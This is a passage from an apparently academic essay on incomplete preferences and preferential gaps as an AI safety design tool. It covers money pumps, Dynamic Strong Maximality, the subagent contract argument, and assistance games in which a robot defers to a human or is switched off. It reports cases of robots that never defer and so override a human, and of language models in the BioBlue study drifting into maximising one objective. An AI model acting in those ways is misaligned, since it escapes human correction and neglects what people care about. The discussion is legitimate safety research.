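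Finally, Thorstad argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do by swapping its rewards. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It prefers to shut down, and it has no reason to act on a rearrangement of those values in which another state ranks highest.

The Dreamland objection also applies to the escape table. If the 999 other outcomes are all ways of counting sheep, an agent's objectives probably won't distinguish them, and the chance of escape will be much lower than 84%. Designers also do not draw utility functions at random. The calculation shows that several vetoes do not guarantee safety when an agent has many options, but it does not measure how often a trained agent would escape.

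### Balanced results from a complete ordering

People sometimes credit incomplete preferences with a balance that comes from the shape of a utility function. *Soft maximin* gives extra weight to whichever objectives are doing badly, without ignoring the rest. In one version from Smith and colleagues, called SFELLA, the agent converts each objective's value x as follows and adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

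The logarithm makes each further gain matter less, while the exponential makes each further loss matter more. The result (50, 50) scores about 7.9, and (100, 0) and (0, 100) score 4.6 each. The agent therefore prefers the balanced result, but its ordering is complete. The two extremes are tied rather than incomparable, because slightly improving (100, 0) to (101, 0) puts it ahead of (0, 100).

The agent also behaves as though it had a weak veto. Gaining 10 on one objective and losing 2 on another scores about −4.0, so the agent does nothing, which scores 0. If it maximised a plain sum, it would accept the change. If the gain is 1,000 instead of 10, the score is about +0.5 and the agent does accept. Under the veto rule, no gain could make up for the loss.

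A *maxmin* investor ranks portfolios by their lowest expected utility over the range of probabilities, which is a complete ordering. Karni and Vierø note that such an investor is inert only when both securities pay the same in total, as they do at the start. Suppose the investor thinks the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6 and now holds 120 rain securities and 80 dry ones. If the investor uses maxmin, they keep that portfolio at only one price, about 0.44. If they have incomplete preferences and follow the veto rule, they keep it at any price from 0.44 to 1. An observer could therefore distinguish the two kinds of investor by offering them trades when they hold unequal amounts of the two securities.

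### Experiments with low-impact agents

Smith and colleagues tested soft maximin in four gridworlds, simple games on a grid. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) had used these in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. The agent receives one reward for performing its task and another, called the alignment reward, for avoiding side effects.

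- In the two bottle games, the agent delivers bottles and may drop some on the way. It can pick up a dropped bottle in one game, but in the other the bottle breaks.
- In Sokoban, it has to push a box out of its way. It can quickly push the box into a corner, where the box gets stuck, or take longer and push it somewhere it can be moved from again.
- In Doors, it can walk around in 10 moves, go through two doors in 6 and leave them open, or go through and close them in 8. The designers want it to close the doors.

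The comparison agent, the best from Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, first tries to raise the alignment reward to a threshold and then maximises performance. Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes in each of nine settings, including the original and others in which they multiplied one of the rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They scored the agents on a weighted combination of performance and side effects.

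After training, the threshold agent and the best new agent performed almost equally well. The differences appeared during learning, when mistakes also count. The table gives average scores over the training episodes in the original setting.

| Game | Threshold agent | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 2.55 | 5.57 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 26.40 | 27.44 |
| Sokoban | 10.91 | 11.06 |
| Doors | 4.51 | 4.31 |

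SFELLA's clearest advantage was with breakable bottles, where it also caused fewer side effects in eight of the nine settings. It kept that advantage when the researchers multiplied the performance reward by 100, scoring 5.38 against 2.04. But when they multiplied the alignment reward by 100, it scored −4.33 and the threshold agent scored −0.21. A version with an exponential function throughout, under which gains above 1 count for very little, fell to −16.27 when the performance reward was 100 times as large. The benefits of soft maximin therefore depend on the function used and the scale of the rewards.

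The threshold agent and SFELLA both have complete orderings, so the experiment compares two ways of combining objectives and does not test whether preferential gaps make an agent act less aggressively.

Telling a system to balance several objectives may not be enough to make it do so. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models long-running tasks, such as keeping several quantities near their targets. The models often began well, but in some runs they later started to increase one quantity without limit and neglected the others, and they usually did not recover. These failures show that a model can understand a set of objectives and still drift towards maximising one of them. They are not evidence against incomplete preferences themselves, because the instructions never gave the models a fixed partial ordering or a veto rule.

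### Objectives the agent does not have

No rule protects an objective that the designers forgot to include. Suppose a battery manufacturer cares about capacity, lifespan and fire safety, and the three scores can add up to at most 12. The present design scores 4 on each. If the agent's objectives include all three, the veto rule blocks every change, because raising one score means lowering another. If the designers leave out safety, a design that scores 6, 6 and 0 improves both remaining objectives, so the veto rule allows it and the agent adopts the least safe battery possible.

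Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study this danger in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and the agent's objective covers only some of them. They give conditions under which continued optimisation drives the person's utility arbitrarily low. They call such an objective incomplete because it omits things that matter, whereas incomplete preferences leave some outcomes unranked. An agent can therefore have a complete ranking that ignores half of what people care about, or a partial ordering that takes all of it into account.

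Leaving out an objective does less harm when it is independent of the others. If random changes affect the three scores independently, an agent that knows only about capacity and lifespan accepts a quarter of them, and half of those reduce safety. When the scores share one limited budget, nearly every change the agent accepts may reduce safety.

### When an assistant defers

An agent that asks before acting doesn't need to know everything people care about. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study when an assistant has a reason to ask. They model this as an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but has to learn it from the human's choices. The robot proposes a change, then makes it at once, does nothing, or defers to the human, who either allows the change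 or switches the robot off.

Suppose first that the human has a single utility function. The robot thinks the change is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, relative to a status quo worth 0. On average, acting at once is worth 2. Deferring is worth 5 if the human never makes mistakes, because the human allows the change only when it is good. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 5 − 8e, so the robot should defer only when e is at most 0.375.

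If the robot is certain that the change is worth +10, deferring can only introduce mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove the general result:

| | The robot is certain | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The human makes no mistakes | deferring is as good as the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
| The human makes mistakes | deferring is never optimal | it depends on the size of the uncertainty and the mistakes |

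If asking carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned from 30 noisy choices and kept only its best estimate of the human's utility also never deferred.

The human may also have several competing utilities and be unable to rank some options. If the robot's designers always insist on an answer, the human may weigh the utilities slightly differently each time. Suppose a buyer's weight on battery capacity averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Batteries A at (8, 3) and B at (4, 7) are incomparable, and the buyer chooses A over B half the time. The buyer chooses A+ at (9, 3) over B about 87% of the time, and practically always chooses A+ over A, because that choice involves no trade-off.

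A robot that assumes complete preferences treats the buyer's reversals as mistakes, though the buyer has made none. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the reversals resemble the choices of a human with one utility function and limited judgement, except that the apparent errors are larger where the utilities conflict. By the earlier result, a robot that thinks the buyer makes errors and is certain of its own estimate never defers, so the forced answers give it a reason to override the buyer.

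The same problem could affect language models, since developers often train them on people's choices between two responses. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure flawed from the start when people cannot answer that two responses are incomparable. Forced choices alone do not establish that the robot always avoids supervision, because that conclusion also requires the robot to ignore its own uncertainty.

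To fix this, they let the human select both options and have the robot learn several utilities. In a demonstration with 100 such choices, their method recovered two hidden utilities, up to changes of scale that left the choices the same. The robot now compares its actions by dominance. Deferring is never dominated if the human makes no mistakes, whether or not the robot is certain, but it is always dominated if the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain.

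Being never dominated is a weaker property than being optimal. Suppose the robot is certain that the proposed change and the status quo are incomparable for the human. In the model, the human keeps the status quo unless the change is better, so deferring leads to the status quo, while acting at once leads to the change. Neither outcome dominates the other, so the robot's preferences permit it either to defer or to go ahead without asking. A designer who wants the robot to ask has to add a rule, such as deferring whenever the options are incomparable.

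Benavoli and colleagues make the robot obey a shutdown instruction by ranking obedience above its tasks, not by leaving some outcomes unranked. They first consider a bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, the robot obeys when it has one task left but not when it has eleven. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. They therefore propose a lexicographic ordering, in which the robot considers its tasks only after complying with the instruction. The human has a single utility function for the tasks in this part of the model, so the ordering is complete.

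## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be exploited?

Preferential gaps are of little use to designers if they make an agent incompetent. A well-known argument about advanced AI, the *coherence argument*, implies that they do:

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse, by its own lights, than another it could have followed.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow such strategies.
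3. Sufficiently advanced agents will therefore behave as if they maximise expected utility.

An expected-utility maximiser has no preferential gaps, so if the argument is sound, no advanced agent will have any. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that step 1 is not established by any of the theorems the argument's supporters often cite for it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows which preferences an expected-utility maximiser must have, but it is not about losses. *Dutch book* theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

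Money-pump arguments rest on further assumptions about how agents choose. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a new professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

The professor's preferences form a cycle. An agent's preferences can be incomplete but transitive, so exploiting such an agent takes a different money pump. Whether one exists also matters for Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the standard form of independence, because they rely on completeness.

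### Two pumps for one gap

Suppose an agent that ranks batteries by Pareto dominance has A, which scores (8, 3). B still scores (4, 7) and A+ still scores (9, 3). A slightly worse version of A, called A−, scores (7, 3). A, A+ and A− are all incomparable with B.

In the *single-souring* pump, a trader offers B for A and then A− for B. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but an agent that accepts both loses a point of capacity and gains nothing.

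In the *single-sweetening* pump, the trader offers B for A and then A+ for B. An agent that swaps only for strict improvements refuses B, so it never gets the chance to swap B for A+. The veto rule that protects the agent from the souring pump therefore makes it miss a sure gain here.

Looking ahead may not help this agent. If it applies the veto rule to whatever it currently holds, it can predict that it would refuse to swap B for A+. Accepting the first offer would then leave it with B, which it does not prefer to A. To reach A+, it must judge both swaps together, for example by treating a plan as its status quo, as in Bewley's main version of the rule.

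A pump is *forcing* if the agent's preferences require it to accept every offer. The two battery pumps are non-forcing, because the agent's preferences also permit it to refuse. If it tosses a coin at each offer in the souring pump, it ends up with A half the time, and with B or A− a quarter of the time each. As Gustafsson points out, this is a poor scheme for the trader, who may just swap one battery for another.

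### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson still thinks the souring pump reveals a fault. He argues that an agent that accepts both swaps knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free, so either its preferences or one of its choices must be irrational.

He argues that the second swap cannot be the mistake. By then the agent can no longer get A. It has to choose between B and A−, and it prefers neither to the other. This reasoning relies on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should affect whether its choice is rational.

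The mistake must then be the first swap, which could lead to something worse than A but to nothing better. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent is cautious, meaning that it avoids such choices.

A cautious agent avoids the souring money pump by keeping A. But a trader can exploit its caution with four offers, all announced in advance. The agent starts with A, and trading stops once it accepts an offer.

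| Offer | Battery offered for A | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | (7, 3) |
| 2 | A−− | (6, 3) |
| 3 | B | (4, 7) |
| 4 | B− | (4, 6) |

To decide what to do, the agent works backwards from the last offer.

1. At offer 4, it can have A or B−. They are incomparable, so it might choose either.
2. At offer 3, accepting gives it B. Refusing leads to A, which is no better than B, or to B−, which is worse. A cautious agent accepts.
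3. At offer 2, accepting gives it A−− and refusing leads to B. They are incomparable, so it might choose either.
4. At offer 1, accepting gives it A−. Refusing leads to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which is no better. A cautious agent accepts.

So the agent gives up a point of capacity at once, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. This pump is forcing, and if the gaps are wide enough, the trader can repeat it to take a large amount from the agent.

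Gustafsson does not claim that anyone is likely to meet this trader. He assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into an irrational loss in even one possible situation, however improbable. Someone asking how AI systems will behave has less reason to make that assumption.

### Remembering what one refused

Thornley replies that agents with gaps can adopt a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. In the souring pump, an agent that has swapped A for B has turned down A. A− is worse than A, so the agent keeps B.

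The policy also protects the agent from exploitation by the four offers. By offer 4, the agent has turned down B, so it refuses B− and keeps A. By offer 2, it has turned down A−, so it refuses A−−. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to A or B. A is better than A−, and B is not worse than A−, so even a cautious agent refuses offer 1.

In the sweetening pump, the agent has not turned anything down when the trader offers B, so it has to rely more on looking ahead. It can see that accepting B would also make A+ available. If the policy also covers options that the agent could reach later, keeping A means turning down A+ for something worse, so under the policy the agent should accept B. It may then take A+ or keep B, since B is not worse than either version of A.

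Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers it will get, and that it can predict its own later choices. He then shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against a strict preference.

Suppose the policy did force the agent to choose against its preferences. The agent has turned down X and can still choose Y or Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent has to take Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both remaining options were therefore worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken X. The same reasoning works with more than two remaining options.

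Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent follows the plan it has adopted unless it prefers to deviate. He accepts that this would block his money pump if rationality required agents to follow their plans in this way, but he argues that it does not. At offer 4, an agent that planned to keep A does not prefer A to B−. It ruled out B− because it could have had B, but B is no longer available. He therefore sees nothing irrational in taking B−.

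This shows at most that the agent is free to abandon the policy. The coherence argument depends on the stronger claim that advanced agents with gaps in their preferences would not follow the policy. They have a good reason to follow it, because it prevents losses without requiring them to take an option they like less. The four offers cause a loss only for an agent that expects its future self to ignore what it has refused.

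### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a general rule. It builds on strong maximality, Bradley's rule for single choices, but applies to plans, which state what the agent will do at every point it might reach. Under *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

- The plan is acceptable now, which means that strong maximality permits it among the plans still available.
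- No other available plan beat it at an earlier point.

At the start of the souring pump, the agent can keep A, swap once for B, or swap twice for A−. It prefers A to A−, so the rule permits only the plans that end with A or B. After the first swap, the agent prefers neither B nor A− to the other. But the plan that ends with A− was ruled out at the start, so the agent keeps B. The second condition only narrows the choice among acceptable plans, so it never makes the agent choose against its preferences.

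The table shows what an agent that starts with A may end up with under four rules. The short-sighted agents consider only the battery they hold and the one on offer.

| Rule | Souring pump | Sweetening pump | Four offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule, short-sighted | A | A | A |
| Maximality, short-sighted | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ | A, B or B− |
| Caution, looking ahead | A | B or A+ | A− |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A+ | A or B |

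All four agents have the same preferences, but only the one that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had. The veto rule fails in the sweetening pump, caution fails with the four offers, and short-sighted maximality can fail in all three cases.

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works on it. It is *opportunistic* if it also avoids non-forcing pumps, and so never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Instead of full transitivity, his theorems need only that a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, never leads back to its starting point if any step is a strict preference. This condition rules out the professor's preferences.

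When there is no uncertainty, even a short-sighted agent that applies strong maximality to each choice is unexploitable, but it is not opportunistic, as the table shows for maximality. To be opportunistic, an agent has to plan, and decision theorists distinguish three ways to plan.

A *naive* chooser picks the plan it now likes best, takes the first step and then reconsiders, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. If it uses Dynamic Strong Maximality and faces no uncertainty, any plan it finds acceptable at the start remains acceptable throughout, and it never comes to accept a plan it would have rejected at the start. It therefore reaches only results that are strongly maximal among all those that were available.

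The same holds under uncertainty if the probability of each event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For example, the chance of rain must not depend on what the agent would do if it rained. The condition fails if someone predicts the agent's later choices and arranges the earlier events accordingly. Petersen notes that naive choosers with complete preferences need the same condition.

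A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from the last decision and considers only plans it would carry out. Gaps in its preferences make this difficult, because the agent cannot predict which of two incomparable options it would choose. Petersen uses a procedure from Wlodek Rabinowicz that solves the problem once for each option the agent might pick and then compares the solutions. In the souring pump, if the agent would keep B at the last step, it can choose either A or B at the start. If it would take A− instead, it should keep A.

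A sophisticated chooser that follows only Strong Maximality can fail to be opportunistic. It works backwards, comparing only the options that remain at each step, and an option can be acceptable among those but not among all the original ones. With Dynamic Strong Maximality, the chooser reaches a strongly maximal result when there is no uncertainty. Under uncertainty, it gets the corresponding guarantee even when probabilities depend on its plans.

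A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan at the start and follows it, even if a later step goes against its preferences. It never carries out a plan that another plan beat at the start, so Petersen gives no separate proof. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. The theorems for naive and sophisticated choosers show that agents with incomplete preferences can have the same protection without doing this.

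These results assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it has precise probabilities, so the gaps in its preferences come from its tastes, not its beliefs. They also assume that the agent knows what choices it may face. If it doesn't know that A+ will become available after B, it may keep A and miss the gain. Complete preferences would not prevent this mistake, since an agent that is indifferent between A and B could also make it.

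### Is this completeness by another name?

Critics object that if an agent always chooses B over A− after refusing A, it behaves as though it prefers B to A−. If so, it has escaped the pump by filling a gap in its preferences. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth argues that an agent using the rule somehow picks one of the permitted plans at the start, and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Gustafsson makes a related argument that if agents have to revise their preferences to escape a pump, their original preferences still seem irrational.

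Petersen replies that choosing a plan, like making a single choice, does not reveal a preference. An agent that picks B over A+ today may pick A+ tomorrow.

Suppose the agent has swapped A for B and now refuses A−. If the trader offers to return the original A, the agent may accept or refuse, because A is not worse than anything it has turned down. The agent acts as if it preferred B to A−, but its choice between A and B is still open. An identical agent that never had the chance to keep A could choose either B or A−. A complete ranking of batteries would not normally produce this difference, since it would rank B against A− the same way whatever the agent had refused.

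Thornley also questions whether reliably choosing B over A− is enough to count as a preference. A stricter definition might also require the agent to take any opportunity to shift probability from A− to B. Under that definition, an agent could follow his policy without forming a new preference.

However, gambles make this distinction hard to maintain. Suppose the agent has swapped A for B, and the trader offers to replace B with a fair coin toss between A− and B. The toss averages (5.5, 5), which is not worse than A, so the policy permits it. But at the start, the agent could have tossed its own fair coin to decide whether to keep A or swap it for B. That would have averaged (6, 5), which has more capacity and the same lifespan. To avoid this loss, the agent has to count its own coin tosses among the options it has turned down. It then has a reason to avoid gambles that include A−, much as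 if it preferred B.

So the objection is partly right. After each refusal, the agent behaves as though its ranking had fewer gaps, and repeated refusals might close more of them, an effect known as trammelling. An agent that has turned down battery design A will no longer choose any of the 23 designs that A dominates among the manufacturer's 55. But the policy never excludes any of the ten maximal designs, because no design the agent could have turned down is better than any of them.

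The agent also needs a memory of the options it has refused, which takes up resources. It can forget a refused option if it has also refused a better one, because anything worse than the first is also worse than the second. In the battery case, ten entries would be enough.

### Does competence require expected utility?

One can always describe the agent as maximising expected utility by including its history in the outcomes. For example, "A− after refusing A" can have a lower utility than "A− when A was never available". But Bales points out that any behaviour fits such a description. He imagines an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. If it values a banana most at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, it is maximising utility.

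We can therefore predict very little from the coherence argument unless we know something about the agent's utilities. An agent that makes the trades in the souring pump could also be a utility maximiser, if it values holding B first and A− afterwards.

Bales, who focuses on continuity, also rejects the claim that every departure from expected utility leads to a sure loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will not accept any risk of C for the sake of A. It would pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10% or 0.01%. The agent avoids the risk in return for its penny, so the loss is not guaranteed, though paying may look unwise.

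He is closer to Gustafsson than to Thornley on completeness. He says in a footnote that he suspects the pump succeeds when the aim is to model how advanced AI will behave, but he does not argue for this. He adds that some formal models of agents require neither completeness nor continuity, but that they might predict too little about what an agent will do.

He also doubts step 2 of the coherence argument. Immunity to money pumps helps an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Such a person could also use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and a complete ranking would not protect the agent against any of these.

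Making an agent immune to exploitation also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of finance. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough states of the world. Bales gives company boards as an example of successful decision-makers that can be exploited. Suppose that on a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they decide by majority vote, the board has the same circular preferences as the professor, yet many boards in competitive markets vote this way.

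He concludes that the risk of exploitation probably pushes AI systems some way towards expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations that they often meet or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This pressure need not give an agent with preferential gaps a complete ranking, because the agent can protect itself against the known money pumps by remembering what it has refused.

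## Would such an agent fill the gaps in its own preferences?

An agent that remembers what it has refused can avoid the known money pumps and keep the gaps in its preferences. But it might do better, by its own ranking, without the gaps. If so, and if it can rewrite its preferences or bind its later choices, it has a reason to fill them. Designers could then no longer rely on the gaps. The best-known argument that an agent would fill its gaps treats the agent as a committee.

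### A committee whose members hold vetoes

John Wentworth proposed the committee model in 2019, after asking what utility function the world's financial markets maximise. He argued that a market of utility-maximising traders is hard to exploit but has no utility function. Its behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which in turn depends on the market's history. He therefore modelled such a system as a committee whose members each have a complete ordering of outcomes and can veto any change. A large enough committee can represent any partial ordering of finitely many outcomes. The battery maker's two owners form a committee of this kind.

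Gaps looked harmless in this model because nobody could pump money out of the committee. The AI researcher Nate Soares later convinced Wentworth that the committee still loses something. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument that the members would all gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. Such an agreement fills the gaps in the agent's preferences.

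### The pizza contract

In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David hold one pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another, which they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but for the pair, anchovy is incomparable with either, just as battery B is incomparable with A and A+. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, John gives up the first veto in exchange for David giving up the second.

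To see the gain in a simplified case, suppose the pair start with mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy, each equally likely, and then receive one offer, also equally likely to be any of the three.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 2/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 19/9 | 19/9 |
| With the contract | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 20/9 | 20/9 |

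The contract changes the result in only two of the nine combinations of start and offer. When the pair have mushroom and the offer is anchovy, they now accept, which adds 1/9 to the chance of anchovy. When they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni, they also accept, which removes that 1/9. Overall, the contract moves 1/9 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them prefer to mushroom.

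The pair now behave as if they had one complete ordering: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Both also gain with all five toppings and three offers, as in the original version. If they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any topping, David's expected utility rises from 3.02 to 3.06 and John's from 3.02 to 3.10.

### When the offers are lopsided

The simple contract can fail if some offers are more common than others. Suppose pepperoni is offered three times as often as mushroom or anchovy. David then gives up anchovy for pepperoni much more often than John gives up mushroom for anchovy. David's expected utility falls from 33/15 to 32/15, while John's rises from 33/15 to 38/15, so David would refuse to sign.

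Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3, which the pair settle by a random draw as soon as they sign. The chance of anchovy is then the same as before, and each member's expected utility rises to 34/15.

The method works whenever preferences are *strongly incomplete*, meaning that the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. Giving up the first veto makes the third option more likely, and giving up the second makes it less likely. If giving up both makes the third option more likely overall, the agent can give up the first veto with a lower probability. If giving up both makes it less likely, the agent can give up the second with a lower probability instead. Since the third option's chance changes continuously with these probabilities,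 some probability leaves it unchanged.

If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, but prefers X to Z. Then it must also have a preference between Y and Z, because otherwise its preferences would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer Z to Y, since it would then prefer X to Y by transitivity, so it prefers Y to Z. The same reasoning applies if it prefers Z to X. X and Y therefore compare in the same way with every other option, and the utility function can assign them the same number.

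Wentworth and Lorell conclude from these two results that only a utility maximiser has no further contract to sign. They don't establish which complete ordering the members would reach when there are many gaps. Choosing that ordering is a bargaining problem, and the members could fail to agree.

Wentworth and Lorell also apply the argument to markets. Most economists hold that real markets do not behave like a single utility maximiser. If so, traders could gain from contracts they have not made, and someone could earn money by arranging them. They treat this as an opportunity, but it also suggests that such gains can go uncollected for a long time, perhaps because the contracts are costly to design and explain.

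### What the members have to foresee

When an offer arrives, each member of this committee asks only whether the new pizza is better than the present one, but when they negotiate the contract, they consider all the offers to come. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency and suggest that it makes sense if something else, such as a designer or a training process, shapes the preferences beforehand and the agent then follows them without looking ahead.

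Alternatively, the members could look ahead throughout. They might then accept a topping they dislike to trade it later. For example, if many vegetarians want to swap sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is worth more to the pair than its taste alone would make it. Its value falls as time runs out, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A contract that only ranks the toppings would soon be out of date, so the members would have to agree on a policy that covers what they might learn.

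They also need similar beliefs about the offers. Suppose John thinks that pepperoni and anchovy are equally common, while David thinks that pepperoni is five times as common. With the utilities above, John gains only if David gives up his veto at least half as often as John does, but David gains only if he gives it up at most 0.4 times as often, so no contract of this type benefits both. Wentworth and Lorell point out that members with different beliefs could bet with each other or buy insurance, which might make the argument work. The mining company's owners used their disagreement over the survey in this way, but the resulting agent's weights changed with the evidence.

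### A prisoner's dilemma inside the agent

Even when a contract would benefit everyone, each member may want to break it. The table shows expected utilities in the simplified pizza case, with David's listed first.

| | David keeps his veto | David gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| John keeps his veto | 19/9, 19/9 | 18/9, 21/9 |
| John gives it up | 21/9, 18/9 | 20/9, 20/9 |

Each man gains 1/9 by keeping his own veto, whether or not the other keeps his. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

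The dilemma also arises when the agent passes up money. Suppose an agent has A half the time and B the other half, and can always swap the one it has for the other plus a dollar. One member favours A and the other favours B. The agent ends up with each item half the time whether both members use their vetoes or neither does, but it also gets a dollar if neither does. However, a member who gives up a veto while the other keeps theirs may lose far more than a dollar's worth.

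Players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they play repeatedly with no known end, or if they can make binding agreements. They may also cooperate if they are copies of each other, or if they can read each other's code and prove that the other will cooperate. The parts of one AI system are more likely to meet the last two conditions than two people are. An agent whose parts closely resemble each other is therefore more likely to fill the gaps in its preferences than a loose coalition is.

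An agent that fills gaps one at a time risks making its preferences cyclic. If it prefers battery A+ to A, it might add a preference for A over B, and later one for B over A+. A trader could then exploit it, as in the example of the professor with the three contracts. An agent that can't check its preferences against each other therefore has some reason to leave the gaps unfilled.

### Choosing policies instead of trades

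Critics reply that the contract only repairs a bad decision rule. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen says that Wentworth and Lorell's agent looks only one step ahead and keeps a default option unless it prefers something else. Thornley makes the same objection. The veto rule also made the agent in the single-sweetening pump miss a gain that an agent comparing whole plans obtained.

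The same remedy works in the pizza example. A policy specifies which offers the pair will accept from each starting point. An agent that compares policies before any offer arrives can see that the veto policy gives David and John 19/9 each and that another policy gives them 20/9 each. Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's rule for plans, forbids the veto policy, so the agent gets the benefit of the contract without signing it.

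Wentworth answers that a real agent rarely knows which trades will be available. Someone who swaps mushroom for anchovy may never get the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. He also suspects that using small decision trees implicitly assumes most trades have no chance of occurring. Petersen replies that his results hold for trees of any size and allow for chance events.

Suppose an agent has battery A at (8, 3) and can swap it for B at (4, 7), with an even chance of a later offer of A+ at (9, 3), which it would accept. Swapping is worth (6.5, 5) on average. That is worse than A on the first measure and better on the second, so the agent cannot rank the two options and may swap or stay. It would not gain by binding itself to swap, because it doesn't prefer swapping to staying. So uncertainty about offers does not always give an agent a reason to fill a gap in its preferences.

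### A gap without a committee

The contract also needs parties to agree to it. Petersen notes that building an agent out of several members is different from building a single agent whose preferences happen to be incomplete. The single agent has no members who could gain from a bargain.

Wentworth thinks the difference is superficial. If the members of a committee would trade vetoes, he expects a single agent with the same preferences to commit to the same behaviour, though he says he has never worked through the mathematics. Another commenter adds that such an agent could notice that its preferences split into parts and trade the parts against each other to gain resources. Petersen asks for a case in which the agent prefers the commitment to what it would have done under his rule, but nobody in the exchange gives one.

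For an agent that does follow the veto rule, whether the contract counts as an improvement depends on how the agent ranks gambles. The contract and the vetoes lead to different pizzas in only two of the nine combinations. In one, the contract gives anchovy instead of mushroom, and in the other, it gives pepperoni instead of anchovy. The agent has no preference between the two pizzas in either case, but the contract makes pepperoni more likely overall and mushroom less likely.

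This case has the same structure as the one with the two boxes and the dollar. If an agent should prefer the gamble with better chances, as Francis and Gustafsson argue, it should prefer the contract. If it may be guided by how the outcomes compare in each state, it need not prefer the contract. If their defence of stochastic dominance succeeds, it strengthens the case that an agent without members would also abandon the veto rule. The agent would not have to adopt a complete ordering, however, since it could adopt Petersen's rule instead.

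An agent with gaps may also have no reason to defend them. An agent that prefers X to Y will usually resist a change that makes it prefer Y, because it would then choose Y when it could have had X. But if it has a gap between X and Y, a new preference for either one leads it to choose an option that it did not previously rank below the other. Thornley concedes this and calls it a serious limitation of proposals that depend on gaps. Even if the agent has no reason to fill its gaps itself, it may not object if something else, such as further training, fills them.

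### How far repeated choice can close the gaps

Gaps could also close through trammelling, without the agent deciding to close them. Each time the agent refuses an option, it rules out choosing anything worse than that option later. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines to what extent this can close the gaps.

Petersen's answer depends on what the agent knows. If it knows the possible sequences of choices, including any chance events, he argues that no trammelling occurs, because the agent chooses between plans at the start and can choose any maximal plan. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts to walk, an observer can tell which it will reach, but this doesn't mean the mule preferred it.

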